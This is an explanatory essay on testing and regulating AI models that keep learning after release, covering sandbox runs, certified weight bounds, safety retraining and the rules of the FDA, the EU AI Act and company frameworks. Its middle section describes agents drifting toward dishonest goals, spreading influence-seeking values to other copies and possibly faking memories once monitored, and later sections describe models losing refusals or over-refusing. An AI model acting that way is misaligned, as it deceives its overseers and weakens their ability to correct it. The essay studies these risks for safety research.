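Suppose the monitor's estimate of a tutor's state, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by 0.001, and the error doubles every week. The error passes 0.1 after about seven weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only a little over three weeks. Weather forecasters have this problem even though they know the governing equations well.

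Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible in continual learning because the updates are highly non-linear and the loss of a large network has features that researchers associate with chaotic dynamics. Random variation in a model's answers would not remove the problem. Users' reactions could stabilize a system or make it deviate further.

Nobody has shown that a deployed language model behaves chaotically in this way. The results of Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning runs varied with the random seed, but that shows only that chance can matter. It would be evidence of chaos only if the gap between runs kept multiplying over further updates.

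Chaos would also affect the map of possible outcomes less than individual forecasts. Meteorologists can't tell whether it will rain in Oxford on a particular day next June, but they know roughly how often it rains there in June. Similarly, if the sandbox resembles real use, testers might learn what share of tutors end up handing over homework without being able to predict which ones.

### More than one place to settle

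A sandbox can mislead testers even when every run is easy to predict. Many systems have attractors, which are states or regions that nearby trajectories move towards and stay in. If a system has several attractors, a set of sandbox runs may reach only one of them.

Take a simpler imaginary tutor, and let p be the share of homework requests that it answers with a finished solution. Pupils who get solutions ask for more of them, so p changes each week according to

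p′ = p + 2(p − 0.05)(p − 0.3)(0.9 − p)

p drifts back to 5% if it is below 30% and climbs to 90% if it is above. A tutor that starts at 25% falls to 7% after ten weeks, while one that starts at 35% reaches 90%. If the simulated pupils never push a tutor past 30%, every sandbox run ends well. But a week of panic before real exams could push a tutor above 30%, and it would keep getting worse after the exams ended.

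Almost every trajectory of this system settles down, so it isn't chaotic. A Hopfield network, the standard example, stores several patterns and settles into one of them depending on where it starts. An observer who watches it settle into one pattern learns nothing about the others. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that saved notes could have a similar effect in a language model, because old notes influence which notes it retrieves and what it writes next. Weight updates might also settle in one of the loss's many local minima, where every small step increases the loss.

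Both obstacles make danger much easier to prove than safety. Testers can demonstrate chaos with two runs that start almost identically and separate exponentially, and a bad attractor with one run that settles into harmful behaviour. To rule either out, they would need to know something about every state the system could reach. The 1.5% limit from 200 good runs is not enough, because it applies only to histories like those in the sandbox.

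Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that ordinary pupils never produce. They might push the tutor into a region where the monitor's forecasts fail, or past a threshold like the one at 30%. The tutor could then keep behaving harmfully long after the attack had stopped.

The obstacle a system meets also depends on what it seeks out. Curiosity-driven learning takes a system through more states, which helps testers find hidden attractors but makes its path more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to avoid surprises should be steadier but may get stuck.

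### Objections to the proposal

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a general-purpose system that keeps learning to avoid both chaos and multiple attractors, but they argue that nobody can know without evidence. They want evaluators to start with today's systems, which already learn through their context and saved notes, and developers to use the results when they design systems that learn through their weights. The plan is sensible, but it gives little help to a regulator who has to judge a product before the results arrive.

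Another objection is that evaluators already do this when they fine-tune a model or red-team it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but argue that evaluators currently don't account for the specific experiences a system will have in use. The difference is partly one of degree. Testing an updated copy, as the impossibility theorem allows, already means testing a trajectory with one step. The proposal adds a long series of dependent steps in which the tutor and the pupil change each other.

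Researchers in traditional online learning test a system fully after every learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose one that learns separately for each user. Their argument is strongest for products like the imaginary tutor. It is weaker for Composer, which had only one current snapshot at a time, and Cursor ran at least its automated tests on each snapshot.

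Output filters take less work than any of this and would still block plainly harmful answers, but they can miss a new ability or tendency, or detect it too late. For example, a filter for bomb-making instructions would not detect that a tutoring model had begun doing children's homework for them.

Another complaint is that nobody can test language-model agents thoroughly even now, because users keep building new ones around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as another reason for their approach, since those agents also learn from context. But the approach could require a lot of testing, because each new agent design might need its own set of sandbox runs.

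### Months on one job

The hardest system to test this way would be an agent that spends months in one job and keeps what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and colleagues, describes how such an agent's goals might change. They rely on arguments and analogies, and report no experiment in which an agent's goals changed over months of work.

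The agent's job is one source of change. A developer can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns whatever helps it succeed in its job. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and an agent under the same incentive might too. Subramani and colleagues mention an existing experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. They also suspect that tasks lasting weeks would put more pressure on an agent to plan around long-term consequences.

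An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. In one form of this, which Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do something similar when they become utilitarians and replace many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. An agent that has to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and may decide that one always comes first. An ordinary chatbot loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent that saves it will start from it next time.

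Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree that agents will reflect in this way. An agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. They reply that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so agents will have the habit, but concede that it is less obvious whether agents would question their highest goals. Some developers encourage agents to do so. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection.

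If many copies of an agent share a memory or receive the same weight updates, a change in one can reach the others. Coding agents that work from a shared instruction file are an early example. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more easily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to later copies, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task does not. In the known cases, which are less direct, some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post prompts that help other people produce the same persona.

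A sandbox would also provide weaker statistics if the agents shared one memory, because 200 agents would then produce something closer to one history than to the 200 they would produce by learning separately. Testers would have to simulate many whole groups to learn how often a group goes wrong.

Computing cost alone might not prevent a simulation of months at work. If an agent does ten tasks a day for 130 working days, running 200 copies takes 260,000 tasks. At Cursor's reported costs per task, that would come to about $143,000 with Composer 2.5 and $4.7 million with Fable 5. Simulating colleagues and running the tests at each pause would add to the cost.

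Making the test realistic is harder. Suppose a purchasing agent recommends a supplier in January, the supplier delivers late in March, and by May a manager no longer trusts the agent's advice. The agent's memory in June depends on all these events and on what it did after each one. Testers would have to invent six months of decisions and consequences that fit together.

Subramani and colleagues consider two alternatives. A company could test snapshots of the working agent at regular intervals, which would use real experience but need a lot of resources. Or it could test the agent without months of experience and hope that the results carry over. They are cautiously optimistic that the second option would be enough for agents that learn in text and can't change much, but they wouldn't rely on such audits as much as evaluators do today.

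The same essay describes some safety benefits expected from continual learning. If an agent's memories are readable, a monitor can check what it has learned as well as what it does. A developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could correct it quickly through further learning, although methods that teach skills well may not teach good conduct equally well. An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest. One commenter on the essay suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember would be harder to fake than its answers, and so would be better evidence of its values. That might be true only until agents learn that someone is reading their memories.

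## Proposals to limit updates so that test results stay valid

Simulated runs can show how a model usually changes, but they can't cover every history it might meet in use. A developer can instead limit the changes. If one test can cover every set of weights that learning is allowed to reach, its result stays valid whatever users write and in whatever order. A frozen model is the extreme case, with only one permitted set of weights. It is difficult to allow useful learning and still prove something about every permitted version.

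### A box of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region of permitted weights for a network that has already learned a task. The developer chooses a property to protect, which in their experiments is a minimum accuracy on the old task. The method then looks for a region T around the current weights such that

average error of θ' on the old task ≤ δ, for every θ' in T

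where δ is the highest error the developer will accept. The guarantee holds for any training data and any training method, so even an attacker who chose the data could not break it. The calculation uses the weights, so the theorem about testing answers does not rule it out.

The region is usually a box, which gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. A filter with two weights shows how this works. Suppose it scores each request as

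score = w₁h − w₂p

where h measures signs of harm and p measures signs that the user is a professional. The filter refuses when the score is above zero. The released weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, and the filter must refuse a test request with h = 1 and p = 2. It does, with a score of 1.

If the box runs from 1.6 to 2.4 for w₁ and from 0.1 to 0.7 for w₂, the score is lowest when w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.7, where it is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. Even this lowest score is above zero, so one calculation proves that every filter in the box refuses the request.

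Suppose an update would set the weights to 1.8 and 1.2. The score would fall to −0.6, and the filter would comply. The method moves each weight to its nearest permitted value, which lowers w₂ to 0.7. The score is then 0.4, so the filter refuses.

The limit also blocks some useful updates. Suppose the update was meant to stop the filter from wrongly refusing a harmless request with h = 1 and p = 2.2. No weights in the box can do this, because the lowest score they can give the request is 0.06. The weights 2 and 0.95 would handle both requests correctly, but they lie outside the box. A box that let the first weight range from 1.95 to 2.4 and the second from 0.1 to 0.96 would include them and still pass the safety test, so the shape of the box matters as well as its size.

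In a real network, which has many layers, the worst corner of the box is not obvious. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If the right answer's lowest score is higher than every other answer's highest score, all networks in the box get that example right. Their method enlarges the box by gradient steps, with a penalty when the guaranteed accuracy falls too low, and then checks the finished box again.

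When a network learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap. The overlap can only shrink as tasks are added, and if it disappears, learning has to stop.

The certificate also depends on a limited number of examples. With N examples that played no part in choosing the box, the true accuracy is, with 95% confidence, at most

√(ln 20 / 2N)

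below the certified figure. That is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000. It applies only to inputs from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't cover a new kind of jailbreak.

### How much the network can still learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, using a small network that learned two digits at a time. They also tried it on photographs, using a larger network in which only the last part could change after the first task. For text, they trained a single layer on top of frozen language models to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. The boxes gave useful minimum accuracies on the old tasks, and the networks often learned the new tasks about as well as networks trained with ordinary methods for reducing forgetting.

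Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for plain training. The loss of learning could be much more serious than the added time. In the hardest digit test, where the network must tell apart all the digits it has seen, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with a plain box. When the researchers used a sample of that task to decide which weights to leave free, average accuracy reached 73%. Without the sample, the best average was 39%. A developer who doesn't know what users will teach the model is closer to the case without a sample.

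A larger box of allowed weights cannot worsen the best achievable result on a new task, because it contains every setting in the smaller box. But it also contains more settings that might break the old behaviour, so the developer has to accept a weaker guarantee or find a more precise proof.

### Why the proofs stop at small networks

Interval bounds become less precise as a network gets deeper and wider. For example, if a hidden value lies between 1 and 2 and the network subtracts it from itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, until the early layers can hardly change without invalidating the certificate. The language experiments avoided the problem by changing only one final layer.

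They also certified a simple property, the choice of a label. A useful bound is much harder to find for a chatbot's refusal, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, uses a ball instead of a box and accepts any update that stays within its radius:

r = m / L

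Here m is the safety margin at the centre, and L is an upper limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights move. For a controller with 84 weights that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, m is 0.481 and L is 53.6, so the proven radius r is 0.0090. With 17,408 weights, r is only 0.00003.

Training inside a single ball improved a 240-weight controller's performance by 2.95%. But the controller moved 0.038 from its starting point, about 18 times the radius that Scrivens could prove for a controller of that size in a separate test, so the improvement relied on an estimate of L.

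To allow more learning, the developer can test the model again when it nears the edge of the ball, then draw a new ball around its new position. Scrivens did this 42 times while training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, and detected no safety violations in 200 steps. At this scale L is again an estimate, so the result is not a proof. A stricter check with 50 prompts also found 20 violations that the original check had missed, and a ball gives little protection if the model at its centre was poorly tested. A companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), reports that a similar method on GPT-2 accepted only 35% of the safe updates.

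Other methods for language models remove the part of an update that seems dangerous, but don't provide such a proof. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that records a layer's inputs while the model refuses a set of harmful prompts. If x is one of these inputs, a weight change ΔW with ΔWx = 0 leaves the layer's output for x unchanged. The method keeps only changes that nearly satisfy this condition. It offers little assurance about prompts that the network processes differently from those in the set.

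Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that such directions can also go out of date. Training may start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and then curve towards them. Under their assumptions, the damage to safety early in training grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply it by 16. One assumption is that the original model matches the developer's safety goals perfectly, which no real model does. The proof is still a reason to recheck the directions during training rather than calculate them only once before release.

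### An unchanged file with a changed model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a limit that works for models with billions of weights, but it protects the released file rather than the model's behaviour. Developers often publish language models in 4-bit form to save memory. Each weight is stored as one of 16 codes, and a scale shared by a block of weights turns the code back into a number. A weight's cell is the interval of values that round to its code.

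Suppose every value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. The model can then calculate with 0.33, and rounding will still give 0.3. The researchers' method, CellFill, trains only this finer position:

w = a + M tanh(z)

The released value is a, and M is the distance to the nearer edge of the cell, minus a small margin. Training changes z, which the software calculates from an adapter. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can move w out of the cell. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

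Liu and colleagues divide their argument that a released file can keep learning into eight links.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some other weights inside the cells also make a good model | Measured | Loss fell on the way from the rounded weights to the originals |
| Software can check every limited weight | Measured | All 6.9 billion in an 8B model passed after each of six updates |
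| Training cannot leave the cells | Proved | The limits of tanh |
| The cells have room for new knowledge | Measured | Models learned 83–99% of a set of real facts |
| The model can use that knowledge | Measured | A 1.7B model combined two new facts correctly 81% of the time |
| A developer can estimate how much will fit | Measured | Gains were small where the model already knew the subject |
| Rounding to a new file restores the room | Measured | This cost about 0.8 points on general tests |
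| The cycle can continue without limit | Open | – |

The proof assumes that the computer stores the weights precisely enough. In two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update, so the check on the finished weights is still necessary.

A model's behaviour can change while its file stays the same, because the model calculates with the finer values. After an update to an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 70.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and rose from 54.0% to 61.0% on a set of difficult science questions. In another experiment, training had already failed when the software moved the weights back into their cells. Every weight still rounded to its original code, but the model was useless, with a perplexity of 2.1 million.

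Liu and colleagues therefore say that auditors must test the running model again after an update. Attackers have used the same intervals to build models that behave differently before and after rounding, and comparing the 4-bit files would not reveal this. The unchanged file still gives auditors a fixed reference and lets the developer restore the earlier model exactly.

The room for learning also runs out. In one sequence, the model learned 50.9% of the first 500 facts, then 42.7%, 35.8% and 29.7% of the next three sets. Each update left about 82.5% of the previous room. If learning kept falling at that rate, the total would approach

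500 × 0.509 / (1 − 0.825) ≈ 1,450 facts

however many updates followed, and by the end of the fourth set the model could recall only 15.7% of the first. When the researchers repeated the sequence and rounded the weights to a new file halfway through, the room came back, but 19% of the codes changed. Testers would have to treat the result as a new release.

### Adapters, resets and rollback

Most guarantees that apply to large language models concern which weights can change and whether the developer can undo the change. Three common safeguards offer guarantees of this kind.

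Training only an adapter leaves the main weights unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained adapters on computer code, German-language summaries and science questions, one after another, and merged each into the model before training the next. Across all six possible orders, the share of 240 harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%. The final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending only on the order of the tasks.

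A reset after each session restores the tested weights, but it must also clear momentum, slower memories and saved notes. It also erases anything useful the model learned from its user. To limit how far the weights move before the reset, the developer can cap the number of steps at n and the length of each gradient at c. With plain gradient steps and a learning rate η, the weights then move at most nηc, which is 0.128 for 128 steps with η = 0.001 and c = 1. This limit holds for a model of any size, but a guarantee about refusals would also need a proven safe radius, and Scrivens gives one only for small controllers.

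Rolling back to a saved version helps only once somebody has noticed the problem. At Composer's pace, a fault that takes two weeks to find is about 67 updates old. Rolling back also can't undo what users have already done based on the model's answers.

A developer can make individual updates removable by training them separately from the same released model. Liu and colleagues reserved a share of every cell for each of several contributors, so that their updates could be added together and any one of them subtracted later. With additional training to keep each update from interfering with other subjects, the updates from two contributors in different fields retained 86.6% of their facts after merging. Keeping updates removable in this way left less room for each one, and with four contributors the figure was 50.7%.

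### Withholding updates from rejected answers

A developer can also exclude rejected answers from training, such as those that a safety filter blocked. This would make an error in one answer less likely to carry over into later ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors can persist through feedback and updates in systems that predict the effects of their actions. The rule guarantees only that the system is not trained on the blocked text. Its safety depends on the filter recognising bad answers and on the remaining examples being safe to learn from.

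Both assumptions can fail. The models that refused less often after training on 50 ordinary instructions had seen no examples that a filter would reject. Discarding examples can also make behaviour worse, as when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls.

Updates could also make a model refuse less often, even when a filter blocks its harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses malware requests with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and p is 0.9. Users dislike refusals, so each one earns a reward of −1. The filter blocks every harmful answer, and the system discards blocked answers, so they contribute 0. The average reward is −p, and its gradient with respect to z is −p(1 − p) = −0.09. One step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 89.2%. Users won't see the decline until the filter misses a harmful answer.

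If blocked answers earn −2 instead, the average reward is p − 2, and the same step raises the refusal rate. Penalizing blocked answers during training is therefore safer than leaving them out.

### Repeating safety training

The developer can also repeat safety training with each update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 examples of a new task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. In one version, the model trained directly on these responses. In another, it learned to match the original model's word probabilities on the same examples. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Harmful" is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, and "over-refusal" is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it refused.

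| | Mistral 7B: harmful | Mistral 7B: over-refusal | Llama 3 8B: harmful | Llama 3 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With safety answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on safety answers made Mistral refuse almost all the harmful requests, but also two thirds of the harmless ones. Training it to match the original model largely preserved the original's behaviour, including its faults. Scores on the new tasks were similar in every version, so testing only those tasks would miss the increase in mistaken refusals. When half of Mistral's safety examples were harmless requests, mistaken refusals fell by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two orders tested, and harmful answers rose by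 1 to 6 points.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) states this kind of choice as an optimisation problem. Training should lower the loss on the new task as far as possible while keeping

safety loss after the update ≤ safety loss before it + ε

A larger ε lets the model learn more but also lets it become less safe. The condition covers only the average loss on a chosen set of examples, so it can hold while the model becomes unsafe on requests outside that set.

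Measuring a model's internals is not a reliable substitute for testing the updated model's answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal. In Mistral, matching the original model kept this direction at a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, but 46.7% of answers were still harmful. Training on safety answers reduced the similarity to 0.718 and harmful answers to 1.0%. A rule requiring the direction to stay the same would have favoured the less safe model.

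Repeated safety training therefore still needs a release gate. The evidence for it comes from three tasks in sequence and a fixed set of harmful requests, while a product updated every few hours would repeat the training more than a thousand times a year. Safety examples might also become less effective with repetition. When Liu and colleagues reused a fixed set of general text through 24 rounds of training, the model memorised it, and its perplexity on other text reached 172, compared with 24.6 when they repeated no text. Using fresh text in each round avoided the problem. A model trained on the same 500 safety examples after every update might likewise memorise the answers and get worse at refusing harmful requests that are worded differently.

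## Rules for products that change after approval

Cursor decided for itself how to test each new version of Composer, but makers of medical devices have less freedom. In the United States, a manufacturer normally must apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the AI in a scanner or a heart monitor can easily be such a change, so the FDA has had to work out how to approve a product that its maker intends to alter.

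### Approving changes in advance

Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. FDA reviews the planned changes before the device goes on sale, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in force since August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The guidance also includes a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

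FDA's previous version, from December 2024, recommends the same three parts. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces the details.

The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states whether a person or the software itself will make each change, and whether all devices will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital. It also gives the expected frequency of changes, which can range from yearly to continuous. For automatic changes, FDA suggests limiting how far they can go.

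In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The original is a fixed reference; Cursor's description of its gate does not mention one. The manufacturer should also keep test data away from the people developing the model and, if it reuses test data, explain how it will avoid bias. If a version fails and the fault lies in the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

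The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

FDA's guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan is legally binding. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. In one scenario, retraining achieves this, and the manufacturer releases the update. In another, the retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

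A language model could also gain an unplanned ability. Users might start relying on that ability before the developer has tested it, even if the developer never advertised it.

### One device and one update

Fibresolve is one device that has gone through this process. It analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the update that followed in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes the device.

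The first version used only the scan. The second added a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the device uses the first version. Both versions were locked, meaning neither learned from the patients it examined.

The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The second version detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, and the first detected it in 34. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the second correctly classified 191 and the first 188.

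The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse at either task, though it did not have to be better. For detecting the disease, the measured difference was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so the new version passed that test easily.

The second version would also have passed if it had recognised three *fewer* patients than the first. The interval would then have run from −9.1 to +1.2, which still excludes a loss of 10 points. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for one update tested on 300 patients, but it would be too loose for frequent updates if the maker compared each version only with the one before.

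### Continuous learning is allowed but rare

FDA's rules cover devices that learn continuously. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an agency panellist confirmed that the guidance applies to models that update automatically and urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with FDA before applying.

Manufacturers seem to have used the plans for occasional, planned changes like Fibresolve's. In October, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) described AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The process is also largely untried on models that write text. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that FDA had authorised any device based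 on generative AI.

China's rules are stricter and do not allow a medical device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer can retrain the model between versions, but must apply again if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Comparing with the last registered version is sensible, but the significance test makes it easier to avoid a new application by testing fewer patients. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% would not be significant if the manufacturer tested the two versions on separate groups of 300 patients, but it would be with groups of 10,000.

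Afdideh and colleagues point out that both US and EU rules leave manufacturers to decide which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback. Their system, AEGIS, makes such decisions automatically. In a trial, it supervised ten rounds of retraining for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one round, the new model detected 70.2% of cases, which was above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original model. AEGIS allowed a loss of at most 1.5 points, so it referred the update to clinicians.

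In the last round, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The new model detected only 42.8% of cases and AEGIS rejected it, but the model already in use also failed on the corrupted data. Refusing the update would not solve the problem for a hospital in this position, because its patients or equipment might have changed since the old model was approved. The trial's thresholds were only illustrative, and most of the difficult rounds were artificial.

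### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets a company plan changes in advance. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers do this assessment themselves.

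Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

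A company could therefore sell a hiring tool that learns from each month's applications without repeating the assessment every month. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely the company must describe this learning. The company might list every planned change and the test for it, as in an FDA plan, or promise only that accuracy will stay above a certain level. The definition also leaves unclear how to treat a long series of unplanned changes, each too small to affect compliance by itself.

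Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If the hiring tool favours graduates of a few universities, for example, employers interview mostly those graduates and hire some of them, and the tool then learns from the successful hires. The provider must design the system to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The provision would apply less clearly to a habit like Composer's needless questions, which also grew through a feedback loop but did not involve bias in the usual sense.

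Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. This could reveal a gradual decline that was not obvious after any single update.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

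Medical AI in Europe must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, which has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn after release. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that manufacturers may respond by freezing their models. A proposed reform would introduce change control plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that these suit anticipated changes but not the open-ended learning of more advanced systems.

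### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. An update therefore doesn't create a new model with new duties, but the provider has to keep the documentation up to date.

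A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new model. The Commission's rough criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A five-hour update would use far less. The criterion is a poor guide to safety, since a single gradient step was enough to make the fragile Llama comply with harmful requests.

Developers of the largest models have additional duties because of the damage these models could cause across society. They can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code requires a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points that the developer sets, such as after a certain amount of time or training. The developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to believe its argument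 for the model's safety no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change by the developer, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

These triggers suit a model that learns during use better than a threshold based on computation. Further training that makes a model more dangerous can trigger a new assessment, and so can evidence that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, even if its abilities haven't changed. But the loss of refusals has to be "material", and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

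### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks that commit them to testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The table compares what triggers a new evaluation under one version of each framework, identified by date.

| Framework | What leads to a new evaluation | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those in the last risk report | A risk report every three to six months |
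| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new or updated product that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | None stated |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None stated |

OpenAI's framework covers small updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, but the company has to test an update to know whether it qualifies. A series of updates could also add up to a large increase without any one of them looking significant.

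Some earlier versions of these frameworks dealt more directly with small changes that add up. Anthropic's previous policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single improvement was large. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's regular risk reports still provide a backstop for such changes. The other two frameworks depend more on somebody noticing that the model has changed.

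All three also focus on increases in ability. A model that kept the same abilities but refused fewer harmful requests would be more dangerous, yet might not count as more capable under any of them. The frameworks do require the companies to keep their safeguards effective, but the capability triggers alone would not reveal the drop in refusals.

### A model retrained every five hours

If a company retrains a model every five hours on its users' reactions, as Cursor did with Composer, the rules that apply depend on what the model is for.

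As a medical device in the United States, the model would need a change control plan that covered automatic updates. The FDA could approve one in principle, but the company would struggle to write it because "the model will become more useful to doctors" is not specific enough to test. The company would also need correct diagnoses to test against. For Fibresolve, surgical tissue was available for almost 95% of the test patients, and specialists considered how each patient's illness developed. No company could collect such evidence in five hours. The company could quickly see whether doctors accepted the model's suggestions, but doctors may accept wrong ones.

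Users would also need to know what had changed. The FDA recommends telling them about each change that affects how they use the device, and summarising its current performance. If a device changed in this way five times a day, hospital staff could not read all the notices. A manufacturer would probably do better to collect data continuously and release a tested update every few months.

If the model were used as a hiring tool in the EU, the company could keep retraining it every five hours under the AI Act. No update would require a new assessment if the company described the retraining process and its limits in the first one and every update stayed within those limits. One assessment could then cover about 1,750 updates a year. The protection this gave would depend on how strictly the authorities read "pre-determined". If they accepted a general description of the training process, the company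 could comply without being able to predict what the model would learn. If they required a description of specific changes, as the FDA does, updates based on whatever users happened to do would rarely qualify.

A coding assistant like Composer would not normally be a high-risk system, so these provisions would not apply to it at all.

If the model were among the most capable general-purpose models, the company frameworks and the code of practice would matter more. Turning on the learning process should itself lead to an evaluation. OpenAI's framework gives enabling fine-tuning as an example of a change that can make an earlier evaluation out of date, and continuous retraining seems at least as significant. After that, most individual updates would be too small to trigger another evaluation. If only the code's six-month deadline applied, users could receive nearly 900 different snapshots between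 reports.

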